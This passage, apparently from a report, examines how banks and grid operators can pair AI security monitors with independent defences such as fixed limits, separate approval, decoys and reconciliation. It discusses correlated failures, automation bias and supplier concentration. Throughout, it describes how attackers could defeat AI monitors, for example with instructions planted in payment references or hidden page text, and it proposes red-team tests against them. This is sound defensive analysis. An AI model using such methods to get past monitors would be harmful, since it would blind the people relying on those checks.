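Correlation between the monitors reduces whichever benefit the bank chose its rule for. The either-flags rule catches fewer additional attacks than the bank expected, and the both-flag rule leaves 400 false alarms instead of one. At the costs used earlier, automatic blocking saves money when more than 2.4% of alarms are real. The share of real alarms is well above that threshold with two independent monitors, but just below it with two correlated ones.

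The rules also differ in how many monitors an attacker must fool. Under the either-flags rule, he must fool both to hide an attack but only one to cause a false alarm. Under the both-flag rule, he can hide an attack by fooling only the weaker monitor, so adding a second monitor gives him another way to avoid detection. A sensible compromise is to alert a person when either monitor flags an event but block automatically only when both do. The person is then still alerted to an attack that fools only one monitor, and an attacker must fool both to have an innocent customer cut off automatically.

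A bank may be using the both-flag rule without realising it if its second model only reviews the first one's alarms and closes those that look harmless. That second model cannot catch attacks that the first one missed, and it can miss more by closing alarms about real attacks. To catch more attacks, it has to check the events the first model didn't flag, which takes far more work because there are a thousand times as many of these events as there are alarms.

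The choice of rule also matters when a verdict is missing. If the software treats a timeout as "not flagged", an attacker who makes one monitor time out can still be caught by the other under the either-flags rule, but under the both-flag rule no alert can be raised.

With three monitors, the bank could let the majority decide. In the original example, where the same tenth of attacks is hard for every model, a majority of three misses 5.0% of attacks, only slightly fewer than the 5.9% one model misses. If the models' misses were independent, the majority would miss 1.0%. Voting works well on the easy attacks, which the models seldom missed anyway, but doesn't improve detection of attacks that half of all models miss. Eckhardt and Lee showed that voting makes detection worse when more than half of models miss an attack. If 60% of models miss an attack, a majority of three misses it 65% of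 the time and a majority of five 68%.

### What makes a second monitor different

A bank can find out whether two monitors tend to miss the same attacks by running both on a set of known attacks and counting the joint misses. Ghanem proposes dividing observed joint failures by the number expected if failures were independent, for pairs such as a model that writes code and one that checks it. This ratio would be 1 if the two fraud monitors' misses were independent, and it is about 7 in the original example. The test needs enough attacks to be reliable. With 1,000, the bank would expect 25 joint misses in that example, compared with 3 or 4 under independence, a difference that is easy to detect. With 100, the correlated pair would show no joint misses about 8% of the time, and the bank could wrongly conclude that the monitors never fail together.

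Counting measures how alike the two monitors are on attacks the bank already has on record. To make them differ on new attacks, the bank can change the second monitor's supplier, how it works, what evidence it receives and the format of that evidence.

A second model probably adds the most protection when it reads a different data source from the first. Yang and colleagues found that four attacks could not be detected from the network alerts. A second model reading the same alerts would also have missed them, but one reading records from the computers themselves might have caught some.

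*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves that models trained on one dataset can all fail on a group of cases that the dataset happens to lack. Suppose a type of fraud makes up one payment in 10,000 and a bank trains on 10,000 payments. The data has a 37% chance of containing no example, in which case five models trained on it may all miss that fraud. Retraining with a different random starting point helps only with mistakes that came from the randomness of training. If the second model learns from its own 10,000 payments, the chance that neither dataset has an example falls to 14%. Training both models on all 20,000 payments would give the same 14%, so part of the benefit comes from having more data. Neither dataset will contain a type of fraud that nobody has committed yet.

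A second monitor that uses a different method can help even when both monitors read the same records. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains the reasoning behind the Littlewood and Miller model, which is that what is difficult for one method may be easy for another. A model trained on labelled fraud is good at recognising fraud like last year's, while an anomaly detector looks for activity that is unusual for the customer. The detector may therefore catch a new trick that resembles no past fraud. It may miss a familiar trick on an erratic customer's account, which the trained model is more likely to recognise.

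Using a different supplier is the easiest change to make, but its benefit is also the easiest to overestimate. Kim and colleagues found one model from Google and one from the software company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no published connection between the two. Ghanem argues that verification standards treat separate organisations as evidence of separate judgement, which is unreliable when both organisations license the same model or build on the same base. The bank should therefore ask each supplier which underlying model its product uses and require notice when that changes. This won't rule out overlapping training text, which most language models probably share.

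The form of a monitor's input determines which manipulations can reach it. A fraud scorer that receives only amounts, times and device codes can't be manipulated by an instruction planted in a payment reference. For phishing, one model could read the page's source code and another only a screenshot, so that text hidden from visitors reaches only the first. Giving copies of the same model different instructions is cheaper but helps less. When Begin and colleagues assigned ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, leaving the ten worth about two independent models.

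The second monitor should also judge the event before it sees the first one's verdict. Ghanem points out that a person who reads a machine's conclusion before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and the same is probably true of a model. If the second monitor works from a summary written by the first, planted text that corrupts the summary also removes the evidence the second one needs.

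## Protective layers that do not depend on the model

Defence in depth means arranging several protective layers so that an attack has to defeat more than one. How much a layer adds to an AI monitor depends on what inputs it uses and what it has in common with the monitor. A second model may share the first one's blind spots. A rule that two people must sign every transfer above €500,000 also has gaps, but neither text planted in an email nor corrupted training data can change it.

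### A €2 million transfer

Suppose an intruder inside a bank's network enters a transfer of €2 million to an account he controls, and the AI monitor scores it as harmless. The table lists the layers that could still stop him or limit the loss.

| Layer | What it reads | What it can stop | What it shares with the AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Amount, running totals, time, destination | Transfers that are too large, too frequent, at odd hours or to a new destination | The payment message |
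| Separate approval | The customer's original order, and the customer's answer by phone | A transfer that the customer never ordered | Nothing, unless the approver sees the monitor's score |
| Decoys | Any use of a fake login | An intruder who is still exploring | The alarm queue, if both feed the same one |
| Reconciliation | The payment network's own record of what the bank sent | Further thefts, and sometimes the loss itself | Nothing, if the record arrives by a separate channel |
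| Manual operation and recovery | Offline copies of orders and contacts | A long stoppage | Backups, if they are on the same network |

Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks, sells a set of limits called Payment Controls. According to its fact sheet from January 2025, a bank can limit the value of a single payment, the total value or the number of payments. It can also block payments outside business hours and payments to countries or banks it has never paid before. A blocked payment waits until one or two people release it. The limits run on Swift's network, so an intruder who controls the bank's computers doesn't automatically control the limits, but could steal the login of someone who sets them.

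Some of the options make the limits depend partly on AI or past data. One rule holds payments with a high anomaly score, which comes partly from an AI algorithm. This rule may be a useful second monitor, but a bank shouldn't count it as a fixed limit. The bank can also set a threshold relative to its past traffic, but this threshold can drift upwards, as the weekly data limit did in the earlier example.

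The evidence a second approver checks matters as much as the second signature. An approver who looks only at the entry in the payment system sees what the intruder typed, which is also what the monitor read. The approver can also check the customer's original order and call the customer at a number already on file, since the intruder probably hasn't tampered with either. A policy gate can compare the entry with a trusted record of the order, but it can't ask the customer to confirm it.

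Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same payments, and it works only if the intruder can't alter both. In 2016 thieves took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank, as Finextra's *Swift unveils tool to help banks spot fraudulent transfers* notes. *SWIFT plans measure to help spot fraudulent bank transfers* reports that the thieves deleted the bank's own records of the fraudulent messages, so anyone who then checked those records would have found no sign of the transfers. Other thieves had deleted a bank's records in the same way in a $12 million theft the year before.

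Swift responded by sending each bank a daily summary of its messages, drawn from Swift's own records and delivered through a separate channel. Swift's *Daily Validation Reports* explains that the summary compares the day's totals with averages over the past 24 months and lists the largest transactions and any new counterparties. It covers the previous day and a person has to read it, so Swift recommends it mainly to smaller institutions. In a bank that sends €5 billion a day, a €2 million theft changes the total by 0.04%, and nobody would notice it unless the money went to a new counterparty. A larger bank can have copies of its messages sent to a separate database and match them one by one with its customers' orders.

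These measures can reveal a theft before the next transfer, though they don't stop the first one. Swift says the reports give a bank the information it needs to cancel messages and recover funds. The bank also needs a way to work without the compromised system. For instance, it could stop all outgoing transfers and release urgent ones by hand, using contact details it keeps offline.

### What the layers achieve together

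Suppose the monitor misses 6% of fraudulent transfers, the fixed limits miss 30% and the human approvers miss 20%. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.06 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.36%.

| Situation | Monitor misses | Limits miss | Approvers miss | Fraudulent transfers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works as usual | 6% | 30% | 20% | 0.36% |
| An attacker defeats the monitor | 100% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
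| The approvers also rely on its score | 100% | 30% | 80% | 24% |

These illustrative figures assume that the layers fail independently, except in the last row, where the approvers' mistakes depend on the monitor's. Real layers probably share other failures too, because a modest transfer to a familiar-looking company is hard for all of them to catch, just as some attacks are hard for any two models to catch.

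Over-reliance also lets more fraud through while the monitor is working normally. Approvers matter most for the transfers that the monitor has missed. If they miss 80% of those, 1.44% of fraudulent transfers pass instead of 0.36%, or about 14 in 1,000 instead of 4. A bank that sees a few dozen attempts a year would have trouble noticing the difference until someone defeated the monitor.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

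Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated verdict and discount evidence against it. The best test of it in security work comes from Microsoft, which sells the AI agent being tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided. A second group saw the agent's verdict on each email, with a short explanation. A third received the emails in an order set by the agent, without knowing that an agent existed.

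The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of those who worked unaided. When it wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% accepted the mistake, compared with 48% who made it unaided, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysts seem to have questioned the agent less when it called an email harmless than when it called one malicious, which helps attackers, who want their emails to pass as harmless.

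The agent's verdicts did help analysts recognize harmless emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts correctly cleared 86% of these emails, while unaided analysts cleared 65%. Hiding the verdicts from reviewers therefore means more false alarms.

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't read the emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with its verdicts. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent finds 96 of these while wrongly flagging 24 harmless ones. Analysts who read the remaining 880 emails, knowing the agent's verdicts, would catch about 13 of the 24 malicious emails it missed. A busy team might reasonably skip that reading, but this would make the agent a single point of failure, which is a serious drawback.

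A medical experiment found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, the error rate was 80.2% for inexperienced radiologists, up from 20.3%, and 54.5% for very experienced ones, up from 17.7%. The bank's approvers, who go from missing 20% to missing 80%, are therefore about as suggestible as the inexperienced radiologists. If they missed 46%, as Microsoft's analysts did, about 14% of the fraudulent transfers would pass instead of 24%.

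Other studies have found weaker effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. This is a good reason to distrust the largest estimates, but it doesn't account for Bono's result, because his participants were security analysts doing familiar work and he paid them partly for accuracy.

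The effort needed to correct a mistake also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. A bank creates the same problem if approving a transfer takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a phone call.

Human reviewers may also perform worse than the model. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed fraudulent investments in 13% to 14% of cases, and AI models almost never did. That study didn't involve an attacker who manipulates the model, and a reviewer who is worse overall can still catch some of what the model misses. But a bank can't assume that adding a human reviewer will improve protection. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber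 Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated component of responsible AI in its field.

### Keeping the approver's judgement separate

Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's output. He cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this order reduced over-reliance, but he treats its benefit for security reviews as an untested hypothesis. In the bank, the approver would look at the customer's order and payment history, choose to release or reject the transfer, and only then see the score. If the score conflicts with the approver's decision, a second person would take the case.

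A model's written explanation is a poor substitute for checking the original records. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) had an AI agent review 60 cases that a classifier had already scored. The agent reversed the classifier's decision in eight cases and was wrong in six of them, yet it often gave a coherent rationale for the wrong verdict. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is true, and an approver can make better use of it as a list of claims to check against those records.

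Ghanem also proposes mixing known faults into the reviewers' ordinary work. The bank could add fake fraudulent transfers with scores that mark them as safe and count how many the approvers stop. It could also compare how often the approvers overrule the monitor with how often the monitor is wrong, because an approver who never overrules a fallible monitor isn't really reviewing it.

The volume of actions limits how far human approval can go. Ghanem argues that when people must approve many actions, they catch less than they would by auditing a sample, provided the machine can take only reversible actions within fixed bounds. He offers no measurements of his own, but the argument is plausible for card payments. It applies less well to a €2 million transfer, which is often impossible to reverse and rare enough to justify a person's full attention.

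### A grid substation

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes the parts of a normally unstaffed substation that connects a wind or solar farm to the grid. A control unit carries out the grid operator's remote commands and reports back, and a local screen displays the unit's data. Protective relays detect electrical faults and isolate them.

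An intruder might open a breaker, or hide a problem behind false readings, without the AI monitor noticing. The table lists other protections that could stop him.

| Layer | What it reads | What it can stop | What it shares with the AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Where traffic comes from and where it is going | An intruder moving in from the office network or another site | Network equipment that also carries the monitor's data |
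| Fixed limits on switching | Positions of breakers and switches | Unsafe commands, or too many in a short time | The control unit, if the limits run on it |
| Separate approval | The command and the day's work plan | A remote command that nobody planned | The control-room screen |
| Independent measurement | Voltage or current from a separately wired meter | False readings, by contradicting them | Nothing |
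| Protective relay | Current and voltage at the equipment | Damage from a short circuit | Its network connection, if it has one |
| Decoys | Any connection to a fake controller | An intruder who is still exploring | The alarm queue, if both feed the same one |
| Reconciliation | The breaker's own operation counter, compared with the operator's list of commands | Further misuse, by revealing commands that the operator never sent | Nothing, if a person reads the counter on site |
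| Manual operation and recovery | What a crew can see at the site | A long outage | Nothing, if procedures and backups are offline |

An attack on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025 tested several of these layers at once. The attackers damaged the control units, and the grid operators lost remote control of the sites. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped.

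Network separation failed at these sites because a single device served as the firewall, the entrance for remote maintenance and the divider between parts of the local network. Once the attackers had administrator rights on that device, they could reach every part. Polish grid operators typically require their control systems to communicate with such substations over a simple serial link. This probably helped, because such a link makes it harder for an intruder in a substation to get into the operator's own network.

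The local screen would be a poor check on false readings because it gets its data from the control unit. If the unit reports a false voltage, a technician reading the screen will see the same false voltage. An independent meter has to bypass the control unit, like the protected third meter in the earlier example.

A protective relay is independent of the monitor but has a narrow function. It reacts to the large currents of a short circuit, and a breaker that opens on a false command produces no such current. The relay therefore protects the transformer but doesn't prevent the outage. Attackers can also disable relays that they can reach over the network, as they did in two of the Polish cases.

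The last layer worked well at a plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how attackers shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and customers never lost their heating. The attackers had come in through a private mobile network that allowed any device on it to reach any other. Investigators took more than three months to analyse the incident, far longer than it took to restart the plant. A plant may therefore be running again while attackers can still get in the same way, so before restarting it should disconnect anything it can't confirm is secure.

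Recovery also depends on records the attacker can't erase. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers reset the firewalls to their factory settings, which destroyed much of the evidence and probably slowed the repairs. Copies of the settings and logs stored elsewhere would have helped preserve the evidence and speed up the repairs.

### The attack on a plant's safety system

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of separate controllers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. It is the plant's counterpart to a protective relay and should work even when everything else has failed. In 2017, attackers targeted one of these systems.

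The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes an attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The attackers moved from the office network through the control network and onto the safety system. There they installed the TRITON malware, which gave them remote control of the safety controllers. They could have prevented a shutdown in an emergency, risking an explosion, a toxic release or deaths.

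Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The investigation of that shutdown exposed the intruders. Without the bugs, the plant might have kept running with a safety system that no longer protected it, and the operators would have had little reason to suspect anything.

The TRITON case did not involve an AI monitor, but the attackers tampered with the safety system itself, which undermines the common assumption that the last layer will still work when the others fail. The calculation for the bank depends on the same assumption, because it multiplies the layers' failure rates as if an attacker would leave the layers alone.

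The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and keeping their controllers in locked cabinets. If other software needs data from these systems, the data should leave through a one-way gateway, which physically can't carry anything back. The controllers have a key switch with a position for reprogramming. The FBI advises plants to audit the keys and display an alarm whenever the switch is in that position.

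The one-way gateway is particularly important for an AI monitor. A monitor that reads data from the safety system may detect more attacks, but connecting it through an ordinary two-way link also gives an intruder a new path to the last layer of protection.

### Decoys

Decoys, such as the fake passwords that Tracebit sells, can reveal an intruder, whereas locked cabinets only keep him out. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so no model has to judge whether the activity looks normal. *PHANTOM* (2026) adds that a fake login still works after an intruder steals it, because he sets off an alarm when he tries to use it.

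False alarms are rare but possible, for instance when backup software opens a decoy file. Suppose that happens twice a year and an intruder touches a decoy once a year. One decoy alarm in three is then real, compared with about one in a hundred from the monitor in the earlier example. A bank should send decoy alarms straight to a person, because a language model filtering them could close a real one.

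Decoys catch only people who explore a system. A thief who pays with a stolen card never encounters one, and a careful intruder may recognise a fake. An untouched decoy is therefore only weak evidence that no intruder is present. *PHANTOM* describes a tool that tailors decoys to the organisation using them. Models of three typical scanning tools flagged 13% of its decoys as fake, compared with 39.1% of decoys made from templates.

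Woollacott's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics*, in ITPro, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tested commercial decoys in trials with 121 organisations. The NCSC found that they can be highly effective at disrupting attacks. It also found that decoys need constant tuning and that badly configured ones may miss threats, create false confidence or even let attackers in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. Decoys for substations have to resemble industrial equipment. PNDC's *Cyber Deception for Integrated Energy Systems* describes a trial of energy-specific decoys that researchers designed in consultation with British network operators.

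### What the layers cost

The main drawbacks of the bank's design are staff time and delay. Suppose the bank sends 2,000 large transfers a day and its limits hold 5% of them. If two people each spend ten minutes on every held transfer, the reviews take about 33 hours of work a day, or four full-time staff. Tighter limits that held 20% would require 17 staff. If the bank tightened the limits without hiring anyone, each approver would have about two and a half minutes per transfer and would probably start trusting the score.

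Nearly all the held transfers are legitimate, so each layer adds false alarms as well as protection. Swift's service lets a bank simulate a rule on its past payments and see how many alerts it would have produced. This gives a good estimate of the false alarms but a poor estimate of how many attacks the rule would stop, because past payments include few attacks and none designed to get around the new rule.

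On a grid, a second confirmation delays routine switching by minutes, which is usually tolerable. A fixed limit can do harm if it blocks an unusual but necessary command during a storm, so operators need a way to override it. The override also needs protection, such as a physical key.

These protective layers need upkeep, which is easy to neglect. Limits go out of date as the business grows, phone numbers on file change, and crews forget how to run a plant by hand if they never practise. Ghanem proposes scheduling unaided practice as a security measure in itself.

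Each layer also gives attackers a new target. Attackers got into the Polish wind and solar farms through the firewalls meant to protect them. In the bank, the account that can change the limits becomes worth stealing, and so does the login to the database of message copies. A printed list of phone numbers adds almost no such risk. If two layers would stop about the same attacks, the one with less software and fewer connections is usually better.

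### Three tests

The simplest test is to turn off the monitor and see what the other layers still catch. The bank could try this with 200 simulated fraudulent transfers. At the miss rates used earlier, about 12 should get through. If many more do, another layer probably depends on the monitor in a way nobody had documented. For example, the approvers' software may list transfers with low monitor scores last, or a fixed limit may apply only above a certain score.

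This test can give too much reassurance, because approvers who see a blank where the score should be know to look carefully. An attacker would rather leave the monitor running and have it report that all is well. The second test therefore forces the monitor to return each wrong answer in turn. If it returned a false "harmless" for all 200 transfers and the approvers relied on the score, 48 would pass, four times as many as with the monitor off. Only comparing the two results reveals the over-reliance. Bono's trial used the same method when it gave analysts false verdicts with believable explanations.

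The other wrong answers test whether the service keeps running. A false "hostile" on legitimate transfers shows how long customers wait and whether the approvers can handle the workload. Refusals, unreadable replies and late answers show whether each part of the system fails open or closed as its designers intended. For a substation, engineers should use a replica to check that a false "hostile" can't delay a protective relay, because a mistake on live equipment could cause the outage they are trying to prevent.

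In the third test, an adaptive attacker attacks the whole system. Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them, so success against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a system would stop a determined opponent. The bank would hire a team, tell it how the layers work, and give it a concrete goal, such as moving €2 million to a test account within a month. The team may attack anything, including the approvers, the settings of the fixed limits and the channel that delivers the daily record.

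If an attacker like this defeats the monitor and learns the transfer limits, he can keep every transfer within them, so only the approvers can stop him and the layers' miss rates can no longer be multiplied as if they were independent. He gets 20% of his transfers through if the approvers judge them independently, and 80% if they rely on the monitor's score. The limits still provide some protection because he has to steal smaller amounts, so the bank should record how much the test team managed to move and how long it took, as well as whether it succeeded. A failed attempt shows only that this team did not succeed in the time it had.

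The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes a model, a limit or a supplier. Ghanem advises keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, because an attacker who knows them can prepare for them. The test should also cover the recovery plan. After attacking the petrochemical plant, the TRITON group broke into a file server there to find out how the plant had responded.

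## Many institutions relying on the same supplier, and what the rules require

A test team that moves €2 million past one bank's monitor has found a weakness in that bank. If the bank rents its model from a supplier, every other bank that rents the same model may have the same weakness. A criminal can develop a disguise or a planted text once and then try it on all of them.

Suppose each of 100 banks has a 5% chance in any year that someone defeats its monitor. On average this happens to five banks a year, whether they use 100 different models or all use the same one. If the models are different and fail independently, ten or more monitors fail in the same year only about 3% of the time, and twenty or more almost never do. If all the banks share one model, and whatever defeats it works everywhere, all 100 monitors fail together in one year out of 20 on average, and none fail in the other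 19. Each bank would assess its own risk at 5% in both cases. The public would notice the difference, because 95 working banks can cover for five that have stopped, but if all 100 stop there are none left to cover for them.

Banks often can't see that they share a model. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, describes in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) how some large banks try to find out. They record whether they customised a supplier's AI, use it unchanged, or received it as part of a larger product. They also check vendors' release notes for AI features that nobody at the bank approved, since a vendor can add a shared model to a product years after the bank bought it.

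Adrian and colleagues say that there are few standard measures of dependence on shared suppliers and that supervisors cover it unevenly, so firms and authorities alike may not know where the largest concentrations are. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) lists three priorities for central banks, one of which is to see more clearly how firms use AI and what it depends on.

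### The CrowdStrike failure

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the best evidence of what happens when a shared security product fails everywhere at once. CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on individual computers. Windows machines that received the update crashed, and many could not restart. The outage was accidental, and the fault was not in an AI model.

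CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mismatch between a file of detection rules and the program that read it. The rules referred to 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st field, so the mismatch had done no harm. The July rules required a particular value there, so the program tried to read memory past the end of its list. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole machine. The software that checked new rules also had a bug and passed the file.

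CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft's estimate, it had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, a company that insures against technology outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft directly lost $5.4 billion, including more than $1 billion at banks. To repair many of the machines, someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days after the crash, that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again.

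A failure of a shared AI monitor could be harder to notice than the crashed computers were, because a monitor that misses attacks seems to be working. If a bank reaches a supplier's model over the internet, its computers would also keep running when the model failed, and the consequences would depend on whether its systems fail open (let activity through unchecked) or fail closed (block it). The $5.4 billion is therefore not an estimate of what a misled or silent monitor would cost.

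How the update reached customers is more relevant. Many had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon so that others would find the faults first, but the delay didn't apply to detection-rule files, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and lets customers decide when to accept them. A bank that uses a supplier's hosted model needs the same choice, since the supplier can otherwise change every customer's monitor at the same time.

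Faster attacks add pressure to release fixes quickly. At a meeting in June 2026, the FSB said that patching software flaws was important but could add to the problems if rushed or done badly, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). A supplier that has just learned of a way around its monitor faces the same dilemma. All its customers stay exposed while it tests a fix, but skipping the tests risks another outage like the one in July 2024.

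### When a model is withdrawn

A shared model can also become unavailable without any fault or attack. In 2026 Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models, was suspended for roughly 18 days. *When machines attack*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, warns that one provider's disruption or policy decision can spread across firms. It also mentions "sovereign access risks", which arise when a bank depends on a model that another country's government could block it from using.

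Eighteen days is far longer than the timeouts and refusals that a monitor's fallback usually has to handle. Suppose the bank from the earlier example uses a language model to sort its 1,000 alarms a day, and an analyst needs ten minutes to sort one. Without the model, sorting would take 167 hours of analysts' time a day, which means 21 analysts on duty every day. The bank might manage this for a long weekend by borrowing staff. After 18 days, it would have 18,000 alarms to account for and would probably have stopped reading most of them.

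Switching to another supplier's model is quicker, but the replacement may need different defences. In the phishing tests described earlier, the same layered defences worked far better with GPT-5 than with Llama 4 Maverick. A bank that switched in a hurry and kept its existing prompts and checks could end up with a much weaker monitor that appeared to work normally. The bank has to test the replacement on its own records before an emergency, and again whenever either model changes.

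Other customers of the suspended model will also be looking for a replacement that week, and the remaining suppliers may not have enough computing capacity for all of them. The FSB's draft suggests asking AI suppliers how they have tested whether they can cope with severe shortages of hardware or energy. It would also make sense to ask the backup supplier whether it has tested for a sudden doubling of demand.

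### Whether sharing makes the sector weaker

*CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Daniel Geer and six other security specialists, makes the classic argument against sharing a supplier. They criticised the world's dependence on Microsoft. Almost all desktop computers ran Windows, so malicious software that exploited one flaw could spread through most of them. They compared this to a farm that grows only one crop and can lose all of it to one disease, and they wanted governments to encourage a mixture of systems.

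The argument assumes that different products have different flaws. That was largely true of operating systems but is less true of language models, whose errors overlap even across companies. Moving half the banks to another supplier would still prevent a faulty update, or a supplier withdrawing its model, from affecting all of them at once. It would protect them less against a believable lie that misleads both models.

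Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attack or breakdown. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate judgement. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second always gets the runner-up, whereas its first choice would often still be available if it had made its own ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together hire weaker candidates than if both had relied on their own judgement.

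Banks face a similar conflict between private and common interest, although the theorem doesn't apply to them directly because they don't compete for attackers as employers compete for staff. If the market leader's model misses 4% of attacks and the alternatives miss 5%, each bank has a good reason to choose the leader, and none is charged for the extra risk that all will fail together. Adrian and colleagues similarly say that private incentives to manage cyber risk may fall short of what society needs.

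Sharing a supplier can give institutions a better-funded model, more information about attacks and faster repairs. If each of 100 banks pays a supplier €100,000 a year, the supplier has €10 million to spend on the model, more than most of those banks could spend alone. The supplier also sees attacks on all of them, so it can recognise a campaign when the same planted sentence turns up at six banks, even if it looks like just an odd email to each one. It can also send one repair to every customer within days, as Cylance did, although that repair left the underlying weakness in place.

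Small suppliers can be worse in practice. Adrian and colleagues report that financial firms in poorer countries rely more on small vendors for custom-built software, which can mean slower patches and longer exposure. They also say that AI is less effective at attacking custom-built systems. A bank with an unusual monitor may therefore be harder to attack with ready-made tools but slower to recover from a successful attack.

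Comparing an attacker's costs with his earnings shows when each argument is stronger. Suppose a thief spends €3 million developing a disguise that works on one supplier's model, and can then steal €200,000 from each bank that uses that model. If ten suppliers serve ten banks each, beating one supplier earns him €2 million, less than he spent. If one supplier serves all 100 banks, the same work earns him €20 million.

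The single supplier can make the attack unprofitable again in two ways. It can strengthen the model until a disguise costs more than €20 million to develop, nearly seven times as much as before, though the evidence on adversarial training suggests that spending more doesn't reliably make a model that much harder to fool. It can also repair the model quickly. If the first victims report the theft and every customer has the repair before the thief reaches a sixteenth bank, he earns at most €3 million and only breaks even.

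Quick repair works against a thief who attacks banks one at a time, provided the victims notice the theft. They may not notice if the monitor was their only means of detecting it. Someone who wanted to stop payments across a country would attack all 100 banks in the same hour, leaving the supplier no early victims to learn from. The arguments for sharing a supplier are therefore strongest for everyday fraud, where losses are visible and attacks come one after another, and weakest for deliberate disruption.

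Sharing data also exposes every customer to false feedback from any one of them. The supplier can limit this risk by capping each customer's influence on training, but the model then learns more slowly from a bank that has discovered something new.

### What the FSB and the IMF said in 2026

The most prominent official warnings of 2026 concern attackers' use of AI. On 31 August the FSB (2026) published a letter from its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Bailey called the effect of frontier models on cyber risk the most immediate concern. He asked authorities to support the safe release of such models, and asked financial firms to ensure that they and the technology providers they share can withstand and recover from attacks.

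The letter treats concentration as part of the danger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes its warning that faster and cheaper attacks could undermine confidence in markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". According to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*, Bailey wants firms to prepare for several institutions failing at the same time, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. In these passages, the shared provider is the victim of an AI-enabled attack. A company that supplies security models to many banks would be an attractive target for such an attack, but the letter does not warn that these models misjudge attacks.

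The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made much the same argument in May. Its *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) says that advanced models make it more likely that attackers will find and exploit weaknesses in widely used systems at the same time, so cyber risk is increasingly a matter of correlated failures. The IMF says the risk is reduced for now because the most capable models are not yet widely available and closed financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, but it expects both protections to weaken. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) in July. That document also identifies critical suppliers and widely used open-source components as common exposures.

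The IMF and the FSB both broadly favour using AI for defence. The IMF, like Adrian and colleagues, wants machine-speed defence under human oversight, and says that the benefits also depend on investment in integration and governance. The FSB's June draft suggests AI firewalls against prompt injection, models that detect unusual behaviour, and security agents to counter attacking agents. The draft also warns that firms without AI may be less able to manage risks such as fraud, and PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final version on "the risks of not adopting AI", including a weaker ability to detect cyber threats.

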